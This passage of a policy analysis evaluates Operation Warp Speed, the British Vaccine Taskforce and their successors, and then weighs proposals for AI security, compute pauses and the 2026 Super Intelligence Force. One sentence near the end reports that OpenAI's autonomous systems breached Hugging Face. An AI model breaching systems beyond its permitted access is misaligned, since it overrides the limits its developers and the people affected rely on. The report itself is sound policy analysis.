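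NIH coordinated the trials through a partnership called ACTIV, which ran nine master protocols between April 2020 and May 2021. Each was a shared trial plan that let researchers test several drugs against one control group. D'Souza and colleagues count four treatments with emergency authorization by November 2020, but this overstates what the programme achieved. The FDA had authorized two of them, remdesivir and hydroxychloroquine, before Trump announced OWS, and it withdrew hydroxychloroquine's authorization in June.

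The NIH's testing programme, Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics, helped 32 products gain authorization and helped supply more than 840 million tests by October 2021. The United States had been slower than South Korea to introduce testing, but that was before the programme existed. The number of tests does not show how many infections they prevented, and D'Souza and colleagues say more research is needed to judge either programme precisely.

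A tighter command or more money might have improved the results for treatments, but neither would have stopped the virus from changing. The vaccine programme took the same risk, because officials knew that new variants were likely but did not fund vaccines with a second viral target, which would have been harder for the virus to escape. D'Souza and colleagues tentatively defend this choice because a more ambitious vaccine could have arrived later or failed.

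### The British Vaccine Taskforce

Kate Bingham, who chaired the British Vaccine Taskforce for most of 2020, described its origins in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). She believed that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had set it up in March 2020 because he wanted a dedicated team separate from the health department. The government placed it in the business department. The first civil servants on the team knew little about the pharmaceutical industry and had no close ties to vaccine companies, so Vallance added a board of outside advisers.

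Bingham, a biotechnology investor, took over in May and reported directly to the prime minister, according to a UK government press release. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* describes a steering group of outside experts and senior civil servants above four directorates, for strategy, international work, commercial negotiations and contract management. The armed forces did not share command, although soldiers later helped the health service with the rollout.

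The taskforce had a protected budget and a dedicated process for ministers to approve spending. In its own report, the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) said that securing its vaccines without these arrangements would have been "inconceivable". The Medicine Maker lists deals for 30 million Pfizer–BioNTech doses by July 2020 and for 90 million doses from Johnson & Johnson and Novavax in August.

Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December and began vaccinating on 8 December, six days before the United States. The earlier start was due more to the British regulator's quicker decision than to the taskforce.

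The taskforce also benefited from work that others had done or paid for. The United States had funded development at Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca. *2021 Kate Bingham Romanes Lecture* (Bingham, 2021) acknowledged that much was under way before her appointment. Oxford University scientists had used their earlier research on MERS, a related coronavirus, to design and develop a vaccine in 65 days. The British case is therefore good evidence that a small civilian body can choose and buy vaccines quickly, but weaker evidence that such a body could have built up production for a country five times as large.

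### Six features and the evidence for each

| Feature | Comparison that supports it | Comparison that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | Bingham reported directly to the prime minister, and the loosely managed American treatment effort had mixed results | Pfizer won the first American authorization while working mostly outside the command |
| Parallel bets | Two of the six OWS vaccines never won American authorization, and Britain also ordered several | The treatment team backed several products too, with mixed results |
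| Guaranteed purchase | Britain and OWS both ordered vaccines before authorization | Pfizer began before its American order, and the antibody treatments also had guaranteed buyers |
| Military logistics | Pfizer had no government staff working in its plants and missed its 2020 schedule | Britain had no military co-command, and Johnson & Johnson fell behind despite federal help |
| Priority ratings | Pfizer went without them and ran short of materials | Vaccine was still scarce after the government had used the Act dozens of times |
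| Earlier public research | Oxford's work on MERS gave it a head start | Merck's candidate, based on a licensed Ebola vaccine, failed |

Earlier public research was probably indispensable, but comparing Covid vaccine programmes cannot show this because they all relied on it. D'Souza and colleagues offer a more useful, older comparison. During the Second World War, an American commission used research from the 1930s to develop the country's first licensed flu vaccine in less than two years. Crash programmes in the 1940s for anthrax and other less understood diseases failed.

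The case for parallel bets is also strong. Pfizer's success is consistent with it, because Pfizer and BioNTech were testing at least four versions of their own vaccine and planned to choose one for the large trial. A company with enough money can make parallel bets without a government's help.

The effect of guaranteed purchase is harder to judge, because no vaccine in these cases reached the public without an advance order. Pfizer's contracts do show that an advance order can leave later supply unsettled. The July contract gave the government a way to buy 500 million more doses, but it left Pfizer to say how many it could supply and when. On 8 December Scott Gottlieb, a Pfizer director, said that the government had repeatedly declined the company's offers of more doses. Azar replied that Pfizer would not commit to a delivery date. The two sides agreed on another 100 million doses on 22 December,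 for $1.95 billion according to Pfizer and $2.05 billion according to NPR.

The evidence that priority ratings helped is mixed. They moved materials between companies, and Pfizer had reason to want them. But KFF Health News' *After Billions of Dollars and Dozens of Wartime Declarations* reported that the United States still didn't have enough vaccine to meet demand in February 2021.

A single command does not guarantee success. D'Souza and colleagues list the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s plan for missile defences in space, among the missions that shared Operation Warp Speed's integrated command, large budget and committed sponsor. It cost about $63 billion in 2023 dollars but never put a working shield in space, because strong command could not make up for immature technology.

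Military co-command has the weakest support as a general requirement. HHS needed people who could handle large contracts and logistics, and DOD had them. The British business department lacked people who knew the vaccine industry, so it brought them in from outside. Both governments filled a gap in their own expertise, but only the United States needed the military to do so.

### Five conditions for a similar mission

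D'Souza and colleagues propose five conditions that a problem should meet before a government launches a mission like OWS.

1. **The problem is nationally important.** It must be large, and leaders must be willing to make it a top priority.
2. **It is urgent.** Losses should mount week by week, and a late solution may be worth much less.
3. **It needs unusual coordination.** If one agency could solve it with its normal procedures, a mission would be unnecessary.
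4. **The technological goal is well defined.** Officials should be able to specify the product, and the basic science should already exist.
5. **The commercial market is inadequate.** Private buyers must be unwilling to pay for most of the benefit to society.

For the fourth condition they use technology readiness levels, a nine-level scale similar to the one GAO applied to the vaccine candidates. They place mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic and consider the middle of the scale most suitable. Robertson (2023), in *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*, suggests a minimum of 5.

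COVID-19 vaccines met the fifth condition by a wide margin. One estimate put the worldwide social value of early production capacity at $5,800 per course of vaccine, while the United States paid at most $40 a course.

The conditions are plausible, but the authors did not test them systematically. They compiled their list of past missions by asking a chatbot for examples and removing the unsuitable ones, and they acknowledge that some choices are questionable. Four of the conditions could also describe many failed programmes. The main difference between the wartime flu vaccine and the anthrax work is how ready the technology was.

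### Alzheimer's disease

D'Souza and colleagues conclude that Alzheimer's disease does not justify a full mission. A successful drug would earn enormous profits without government help, and the disease is not infectious, so treating one patient does not protect others. They also consider it less urgent than a pandemic, but they see a use for some features of OWS, such as funding neglected approaches and speeding up clinical trials. The federal government spent $3.8 billion on Alzheimer's research in 2023 without a special command.

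Their argument about urgency is the least convincing. Alzheimer's meets one of their own tests for urgency because it harms more people every week, and they expect it to become the first or second leading cause of lost years of life in rich countries by 2040. Their point about the market is stronger, although long trials use up much of a drug's patent life. They suggest that longer patents would address this problem more directly than a mission would.

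Azar objected to a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's on scientific grounds. He told Statecraft that OWS was about "execution", not discovery. Scientists had more than a hundred vaccine candidates to choose from, and they knew the immune system could defeat the virus because people could recover from COVID-19. The remaining work was mostly trials and manufacturing, which money and organization could speed up. For Alzheimer's, researchers were still debating whether the cause was the protein amyloid, tangles of another protein called tau, or something else. Azar would support a Warp Speed for the disease once scientists understood its cause and how a treatment would work.

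Azar's distinction is useful but not absolute, since he also called the mRNA platform "totally unproven" before the pandemic. OWS could accept that uncertainty because it had two other platforms and a target that scientists had good reason to trust. Azar also warned against assuming that the programme would work again, even for a new virus. Officials had calculated the odds for their candidates, but he admitted he had never thought about what to do if all six failed.

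### Carbon removal

D'Souza and colleagues consider removing carbon dioxide from the air a better candidate. Almost all the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, so companies have little reason to pay for it without a subsidy or legal requirement. Officials can also measure the tons removed and the price. D'Souza and colleagues suggest a goal of one billion tons a year by 2030 at less than $100 a ton, rising to six billion by 2050.

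At $100 a ton, the 2030 target would cost $100 billion a year, more than five times the $18 billion OWS budget. The 2050 target would cost $600 billion a year. The Environmental Protection Agency values the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide at $190, so the benefits would be nearly twice the cost if the price fell to $100.

The proposal fits the market condition well but the urgency condition less well. D'Souza and colleagues compare a mission to a sprint that nobody can sustain, and this one would last more than two decades. The buyer would also have to keep paying every year, whereas the first vaccine orders were for a fixed number of doses. Some methods, such as planting trees, are old, and others have never worked cheaply at scale, so a single crash programme would suit only some of them.

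Robertson argues that governments can use the features of OWS separately when a problem does not justify the whole programme. Guaranteed purchase suits carbon removal best, and companies have already tried it without a federal command. In 2022 the payments company Stripe and several partners committed $925 million to buy future carbon removal through a venture called Frontier.

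## What happened to the command after the emergency, and the case for standing authority

The joint command's first memorandum was set to expire on 31 January 2021, in the middle of the vaccination campaign, and HHS and DOD extended it only 17 days before then. In April 2021 they agreed to end the joint command on 31 December. The HHS secretary now had overall direction, but DOD officials still led most of the vaccine work, so HHS had about eight months to learn to do it alone.

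### Handing DOD's work to HHS

In July 2021 HHS and DOD set up a transition team with a chair from each department. They divided the command's work into nine areas, from supply and distribution to budgeting and legal advice, GAO reported in its January 2022 audit. By mid-October DOD officials were doing the work while training their HHS counterparts. After about a month HHS took over the work and DOD assisted. The partnership dissolved on 31 December, as planned.

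GAO doubted that HHS was ready to take over. Only two of the nine areas, external affairs and budgeting, had written milestones for the handover. In five others, a senior official had approved the transfer without a record of what HHS had achieved. HHS said its own staff already supported the remaining two.

The loss of DOD's specialists worried GAO more. HHS judged that it had enough people in three of the seven areas it assessed, but it had no strategy for filling the gaps in the other four. In supply, production and distribution, it lacked people with logistics skills, so it hired a contractor in October. On 1 December HHS was still waiting for the contractor's staff and had taken over none of that area's work. DOD personnel were due to continue past the deadline, and DOD had also agreed to keep helping HHS buy vaccines until at least September 2023. So the command closed on time partly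 because some of its work continued under other agreements. GAO described a risk of interruption but did not report an actual one.

The departments had begun to collect lessons in August 2021, but they planned to ask only the command's own staff, while GAO interviewed the vaccine companies. Two of the companies had sometimes reported the same information to several agencies and could not tell who in the government made decisions, although this improved with time. GAO also learned that the DOD office responsible for many of the vaccine agreements had only 10 to 12 employees directly supporting the command. The office received permission to add about 75 people in roughly May 2021, a year after the launch.

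GAO made five recommendations. It asked HHS to fill the staffing gaps and DOD to help until that was done. It also asked HHS to keep a proper schedule for the remaining vaccine work, and asked both departments to consult outsiders about lessons. GAO has since closed four as implemented and one as no longer valid.

That record is weaker than it looks because the changes came slowly. HHS settled its hiring plan in June 2023, 17 months after the command closed. It took until November 2024 to show GAO that it had made the first group of temporary posts permanent, and to document that it had consulted the vaccine companies for its after-action review, which it had drafted in March 2022. The schedule never fully met GAO's standards, and GAO dropped the matter because the vaccine work was over.

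### The office that inherited the work

On 1 January 2022 the command became the HHS Coordination Operations and Response Element (H-CORE). It belonged to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that Robert Kadlec had led in 2020 and that includes BARDA. The Federal Register notice *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2024) gave ASPR "sole responsibility" for developing, manufacturing and distributing the nation's COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The notice also abolished H-CORE's offices for security, for coordinating vaccine development and for coordinating treatments. H-CORE kept its supply and distribution office and gained one for infectious disease response. Two and a half years after the handover, it was mainly a logistics and planning unit.

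H-CORE then lost its dedicated funding. It had a budget line of $15 million in fiscal year 2025, but ASPR's (2026) operating plan lists nothing for it in fiscal 2026, which began less than a year after HHS had told GAO about the permanent posts. The president requested nothing for it for 2027 either. Some staff may remain, because ASPR could pay them from another account.

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) and ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

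| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-CORE | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| BARDA's advanced research, including salaries | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield, which buys products for emergencies | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Medical Reserve Corps, a volunteer force | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All of ASPR | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

The rest of ASPR has the equivalent of 950 full-time staff, 268 of them at BARDA. An earlier ASPR budget page gave 1,246 for 2023, but the two counts may not be comparable. BARDA can also sign other transaction agreements through two industry groups of its own, one that develops products and one that builds up domestic manufacturing. In 2020, HHS relied on DOD for these agreements. The two groups are probably the most useful capacity HHS has gained since the emergency.

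Congress has protected most of ASPR's funding. For 2026 the president requested $2.8 billion for the agency, and Congress provided $3.7 billion. H-CORE was one of the few budget lines that Congress did not protect.

ASPR's place in HHS has been less secure. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, proposed in 2025 to fold the agency into CDC. Former officials told NOTUS that the move could stop ASPR from doing its job (*A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*). By September 2025 HHS had not carried out most of the wider reorganization, and lawsuits were still under way, according to Grantmakers In Health (2025), a network of health charities. In October 2026 ASPR still described itself as part of HHS when it invited applications for two advisory boards (*HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness*, 2026).

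The staff for coordination above HHS has shrunk further. The White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy went from 15 employees in 2024 to two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). If another pandemic began now, HHS would have more contracting tools than in early 2020, but it would again have to ask DOD for logistics staff.

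### Project NextGen, the successor without a joint command

In May 2023 HHS announced Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. BioPharma Dive called it a successor to Operation Warp Speed. HHS ran it through BARDA and NIH, without a general or a board of two secretaries, so it is the closest thing to a test of what the department could do by itself.

The first large awards came that August and totalled $1.4 billion. GovCon Wire reported that $1 billion went to four firms that run clinical trials, $326 million to Regeneron for an antibody to prevent infection, and $100 million to a nonprofit investor in health technology. In June 2024 BARDA chose three vaccines, given as a pill or nasal spray, to fund through phase 2b trials, which are mid-sized tests of whether a vaccine works. Healthcare Purchasing News' *BARDA Announces $500 Million Project NextGen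 Funding for Novel COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) lists $453 million for Vaxart, $40 million for Cyanvac and $34 million for Castlevax.

HHS therefore took 13 months to go from announcing NextGen to funding these trials. OWS had two phase 3 trials under way ten weeks after its launch.

The programme began to lose vaccine projects in 2025. On 11 April, BARDA ended its award to GeoVax, an Atlanta company with a vaccine in a mid-stage trial. This was one of a series of terminations described in Fierce Biotech's *HHS abruptly terminates funding for Atlanta biotech’s next-gen vaccine study*. Codagenix's award of up to $389 million for a nasal vaccine also appears to have ended that year with little of the money spent, according to GHTC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for global health research. HHS also moved NextGen money to a vaccine project that a political appointee had picked. Two officials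 told CBS News that it was unusual to do this without vetting by career scientists or outside reviewers.

Vaxart lost the largest of the three June awards. On 5 August 2025, Advanced Technology International, the nonprofit that had also passed OWS money to vaccine makers, told Vaxart to stop its trial, which was planned for 10,000 people. PharmTech's *BARDA Pulls Plug on Vaxart Oral COVID Vaccine Trial After mRNA Rollback* (2025) reports that the trial's safety board had just allowed it to continue unchanged.

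NextGen is a poor test of command structure, however. Its budget was less than a third of OWS's $18 billion, and its goal was harder, because the new vaccines had to protect for longer or against many coronaviruses. Demand for COVID-19 products was also already falling when it began. Under those conditions, a joint command might have been nearly as slow. Still, the comparison shows that HHS returned to its ordinary pace once it had no deadline, even with billions of dollars and a successful model to copy. The cancellations are weak evidence about HHS's competence, because new political leaders ordered them.

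### The mRNA cancellations and the need for a sponsor

On the day Vaxart received its notice, HHS announced that it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth about $500 million (Van Arnum, 2025, *US Gov’t Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*). Vaxart's vaccine pill does not use mRNA, but its trial compared the pill with an mRNA vaccine. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Their protection against infection fades within months, but they made up almost all the early doses in the campaign that ended the worst of the pandemic for Americans.

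Donald Trump, who had launched OWS and often claimed credit for it, was president in August 2025, so the cancellations cannot simply be a new party discarding its predecessor's programme. The change of party in 2021 did much less damage. President Biden dropped the name but kept the contracts and bought more doses, because he needed the vaccines too. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the people in office wanted the product.

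D'Souza and colleagues list a committed government sponsor among the features that innovation missions share, and the mRNA projects fit that view. The projects also complicate the argument for standing authority. BARDA is a standing body whose legal authorization has no expiry date. That kept BARDA in existence but did not protect its projects, because the government can usually end a contract whenever it chooses.

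### For commands that form and dissolve with the emergency

D'Souza and colleagues make the fullest case for temporary commands, based on how people behave in a crisis. When participants believe they face a threat like a war or a pandemic, experts leave better-paid jobs, departments lend their best staff, and senior officials sign in a day what would normally wait for months. D'Souza and colleagues say these one-time exceptions place a high "metabolic" burden on everyone involved. A government that tried to work like this all the time would exhaust its staff and gradually turn the exceptions into new routines.

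Their historical example is the office that coordinated American military research during the Second World War. Irvin Stewart, its deputy director, wrote in 1948 that "not all the king's horses nor all the king's men" could have kept the group together after the war ended. OWS did not last either. It returned to a more standard bureaucratic process within about a year and, in their view, struggled to coordinate new vaccines against variants.

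A closing date also limits power. OWS let a small group commit billions of dollars with little competition and, for months, little disclosure. Voters may accept that for a year and a half in an epidemic, but a permanent body with the same freedoms would need much tighter control, which would slow it down considerably.

Standing bodies can also prepare for the wrong thing. In 2012 HHS set up three centres to make medical products in emergencies, partly in response to problems in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Emergent's plant in Baltimore, which ruined hundreds of millions of vaccine doses, was part of this scheme. The government had paid for eight years to have this capacity ready, but it was not ready when COVID-19 arrived. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* describes the centres' failures during the pandemic, and GAO advised HHS to assess the known risks systematically before building a replacement.

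### For powers, staff and agreements that exist beforehand

The argument for standing authority is that a government loses time if it has to create an organization during an emergency. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), written for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, reports that some federal medical teams had no clear direction in the first hours. Some went to staging areas that did not match the need, where trained people waited while others worked out how to use them. After Hurricane Katrina exposed further gaps, Congress passed a law in 2006 that brought federal medical preparedness under one framework and created the post of assistant secretary for preparedness and response. ASPR has an interest in telling this story because the law created it, but Kadlec did propose OWS while he held that post.

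OWS relied mostly on standing authority, such as BARDA's funding and the Army's 2016 agreement with its consortium. The command was new, but it could move quickly because it mostly directed institutions that already had money, contracts and legal powers.

It lacked staff who had practised using those powers. Even DOD's buyers told GAO that they used some of their contracting methods for the first time in the pandemic. Oversight was also improvised, and writing its rules before the emergency would not have slowed the response.

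The strongest evidence for standing authority comes from Alex Azar. He had good reason to praise improvisation, but he asked for a written playbook for merging departments because he thought his friendship with Mark Esper had been lucky.

Standing capacity depends on annual funding, a weakness its advocates rarely mention. In its plan for a government shutdown, HHS warned that ASPR's support to disaster areas would be "slow to muster". H-CORE, which had a budget of $15 million, lasted less than four years.

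The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different things. The case for temporary commands is strongest for leadership and exceptions to the rules, which people tolerate only for a while. Standing authority makes the most sense for contracts, trained staff and oversight rules, which take months to create and cost little to keep. OWS combined temporary command with standing authority, partly by accident.

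### Designs in between, and what they would have saved in 2020

A government could prepare the parts of an emergency command in advance without activating it. Each of the following designs would have made a different change in the spring of 2020.

Kadlec and Peter Marks sent their proposal on 12 April, Trump announced the programme 33 days later, and the departments signed their agreement in June. If the departments had signed a memorandum in advance naming the board, the chief officers and the division of work, Azar and Esper could have started in the week of the proposal. This would have saved less than the full 33 days, because BARDA and NIH were already funding vaccines, and the time saved would have been mostly in DOD's work on factories and supplies. Ahuja and colleagues' estimate implies that each week saved was worth about $30 billion, so even a few days would have been worth many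 thousands of times the cost of the lawyers' time.

**Reserve staff.** A list of contracting officers, logisticians and auditors, trained once a year and released by their agencies on request, would have given the DOD buying office in April 2020 the 75 or so people it could add only a year later. The existing staff were working longer hours to make awards quickly, so the reserve might have saved only days on each contract. It would probably have helped more with supervision. BARDA's analysts warned about Emergent's plant in April, and a larger team might have followed up before the order in May, although nobody can show that it would have. Reserves can be cheap. The Medical Reserve Corps has more than 260,000 volunteers and costs $6.24 million a year, about $24 per volunteer. The president has twice proposed to abolish it.

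Officials could agree beforehand on **a trigger**, an event that starts the command. If the president's emergency declaration of 13 March had been the trigger, the command would have begun nine weeks before it was announced. No other measure on the list could save as much time, but the command would also have needed money, and Congress did not provide the main funds until later that month. A trigger that is too broad would also start the command when it isn't needed. In April 2026 HHS declared a public health emergency in Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands because of a typhoon, and a rule tied to any such declaration would have called in generals and vaccine experts to deal with storm damage. A better rule would require the two secretaries to decide within a few days of a national declaration whether to activate the command, and to give their reasons in writing if they declined.

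A sunset date is useful later in an emergency, but it would have saved no time in spring 2020, except perhaps by making DOD more willing to lend people. The dates chosen for OWS were somewhat arbitrary. The first fell eleven days after a new president took office, and the last came before HHS had taken over supply and distribution. The departments could instead have closed OWS only after a test was met, such as HHS running each area alone for a month, with a final deadline that only Congress could extend.

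In a yearly exercise, HHS staff could have practised issuing priority ratings under the Defense Production Act before they needed to use it. Participating companies would have learned which official to report to, something two of them were still unsure about in 2020. Local health departments could also have taken part, since the programme's own planning exercises later that year left some of them out. It is hard to estimate how much time these exercises would have saved, because an exercise only helps if someone then fixes the problems it exposes.

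These designs would survive budget cuts better than H-CORE did, because a memorandum and a list of names need almost no money. But a memorandum signed by two secretaries does not bind their successors, who could ignore it as easily as Azar feared a different defence secretary would have ignored his call. Congress could write the trigger and the reporting duties into law, so that a reluctant secretary would at least have to refuse in public.

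## Proposals for an AI Warp Speed and the Super Intelligence Force

Some AI proposals resemble Operation Warp Speed in that they would have the government speed up work that companies would do late or not at all. Others would let governments stop companies from training dangerous systems. The two proposals below, one of each kind, copy little of Operation Warp Speed itself. The Trump administration has so far adopted neither approach. In October 2026 it set up the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), a coordinating group of senior officials with no announced budget.

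### A sprint to protect AI models from theft

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme of two to three years to protect American AI systems from foreign governments. A thief would mainly want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Security Level 5 is the highest level on a scale from an earlier RAND report, and a system at that level should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

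The Institute for Progress, which also wrote about reusing the Warp Speed model, published the essay. Nevo never mentions Operation Warp Speed, so the essay is not a proposal to copy the programme, but its reasoning is similar. Nevo argues that companies would suffer only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state tampered with their systems, and that a company spending heavily on security would lose ground to its competitors. Vaccine makers also stood to earn only a small part of their product's value to society. Nevo wants the government to develop security tools before anyone knows whether the country will need them, much as OWS paid for doses before the trials had finished.

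The command would be much looser. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead a process involving the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. Each agency would keep its own tasks and budget. Nevo says each action is worth taking even before that process exists. This makes the plan robust, but it leaves authority as fragmented as it was for vaccines in early 2020.

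The largest item is a set of highly secure data centres that the government would own and partners would help run. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars, which Congress would presumably have to provide. Officials would first study feasibility, then build small pilots, and then build the full-scale sites, a cautious sequence that OWS abandoned. Starting the large sites during the pilots would save time, but a failed design could then waste billions.

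Nevo's plan differs from Warp Speed in two further ways. It calls for research to bring new hardware protections to at least level 5 on the nine-level readiness scale, which implies that some are below it now. Robertson suggested level 5 as the minimum for starting a Warp Speed programme, so this part of the plan still includes the kind of discovery that Azar thought unsuitable for one. The plan also lacks an outside judge like the FDA. The NSA would help companies examine their code and then lead quarterly mock attacks on their systems, so it would partly be testing its own work. These attacks could expose weaknesses, but if they failed, that would not show that the systems were secure against other teams.

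### A pause button for computing power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt the training of the most powerful models by restricting compute, the processing power that training requires. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The tools include chips that will not run above a limit, an international register of chips, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas.

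The evidence that they had OWS in mind is weak. Their abstract lists "pandemic-era vaccine coordination" among its analogues, but that phrase fits COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, at least as well. Their summary relies on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons and on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls.

They note that regulatory proposals often call for closer scrutiny above two thresholds: 10²⁵ calculations for a whole training run, and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a group of connected chips. A group of chips at the second threshold, running at full speed, would reach the first in 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At a third of full speed, it would take about three and a half days. The OWS board approved investments once a week, so a similar board could easily meet too late to stop such a run. The limits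 would have to be in place beforehand, in the chips or in the licences to use them, as they propose.

Any fixed limit would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The authors suggest that an expert panel revise the limits regularly and lower them when a model matches the previous best with less compute.

Most OWS tools would be of little use for a pause, because advance purchases and development money pay companies to do something they already want to do. A pause is closer to the FDA's power to keep a vaccine off the market. OWS's list of critical supplies is a better precedent, because officials trying to trace chips would also need to know who makes a scarce input and who is waiting for it.

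The legal demands are much greater than in 2020, when almost all the necessary powers already existed. A global pause would need an international agreement and national laws to enforce it. In its summary, the paper calls on policymakers, chip makers, AI laboratories and international bodies to start planning, but it names no one to lead the work and gives no budget. It does not assume that the political will exists, and it acknowledges that some mechanisms, particularly changes to hardware, are not ready to use.

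### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration has relied on companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September 2026 the president met AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

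Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. Even Pfizer's first vaccine contract let the government withhold payment until doses arrived, while the accord gives the government no comparable leverage over the companies.

### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force

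Trump announced the Force on 4 October in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. The Force is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Trump named four leaders:

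- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who heads the Force and is also the White House "AI czar";
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering at the Defense Department;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service.

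They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry.

Most public information about the Force's work comes from a copy of its charter that the *Wall Street Journal* and Politico obtained. The White House had released no official details of the Force's powers, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are also members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

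Under the charter, the Force must report to Trump and Wiles within 120 days on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the effects of too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force must also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing authorities.

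It may also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. During OWS, officials learned too late of Pfizer's shortfall in 2020, which is a good argument for such a requirement.

### Legal basis, money and staff

Published accounts disagree about how the Force was created. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces it to an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. But the full text of that order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, contains no mention of a task force. In the order, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

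The known basis for the Force is therefore the president's announcement and an unpublished charter. Azar and Esper also created their command without a statute, and a president can ask his own appointees to work together. But neither the announcement nor the charter can give Clayton the FTC's powers to investigate companies or the Defense Department's money, so each leader still has to act through his own agency.

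Neither Trump's post nor the press accounts of the charter mention a budget or a dedicated staff. A group that only writes a report may need little of either. Trump had said in September that he would model his AI force on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times, but the two bodies have little in common besides similar names. Congress created the Space Force in 2019 as a branch of the armed forces, with its own personnel and a budget of billions of dollars.

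### The Justice Department's task force

The clearest early result was a Super Intelligence Task Force within the Justice Department. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it by memorandum on 13 October, nine days after Trump's announcement, and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force is separate from the Force and serves as the department's main point of contact with it.

The memorandum sets out six tasks, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will organize the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep investigations from interfering with one another, and recommend which offences to pursue first. It will also be the contact for the Force, take over an AI task force that the previous attorney general announced in January, and write guidance for prosecutors and advise on new laws.

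Blanche or two of his deputies will chair the task force. The FBI, the National Security Division and the Antitrust Division are among those sending representatives. The task force also takes over the January group's staff and open cases, so it already has people and work. Nobody has yet reported that the Force has either.

If the task force requests notice, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle a case. They do not appear to need its approval. National Law Review expects the notice requirement to slow investigations. ExecutiveGov reports that Blanche ruled out a process that delays cases, and that prosecutors can skip notice when there is an imminent threat to the public or evidence might be lost. The task force designs the process, so whether it causes delays will depend on how often the task force requests notice.

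Its main targets are foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. This fits Trump's view that law enforcement can deal with bad actors, but it is less suited to the incidents that had alarmed Washington, which began in July when OpenAI's autonomous systems breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such a case there may be no criminal using the system, and prosecutors would have to examine the company that built it. Stephen Weiss, one of the two deputies, came closest to addressing this problem when he said the department would press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave.

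### The Force beside the 2020 command

| Feature | Operation Warp Speed in 2020 | Super Intelligence Force as described in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Authorized vaccines and 300 million doses | A report, and continued American leadership in AI |
| Deadline | January 2021 | 120 days for the report, none for the wider aim |
| Money | About $10 billion at launch, $18 billion by October | None announced |
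| Legal basis | Agreement between two departments, using powers they already held | President's announcement and unpublished charter |
| Top level | Board chaired by two cabinet secretaries | Clayton and three vice chairs, reporting to the president and his chief of staff |
| Operations chief | General Gustave Perna | None announced |
| Hold over companies | Contracts, payments and priority ratings | Voluntary accord, plus each agency's existing powers |
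| Independent regulator | FDA, outside the command | No equivalent for AI, and the FTC chairman is a vice chair |

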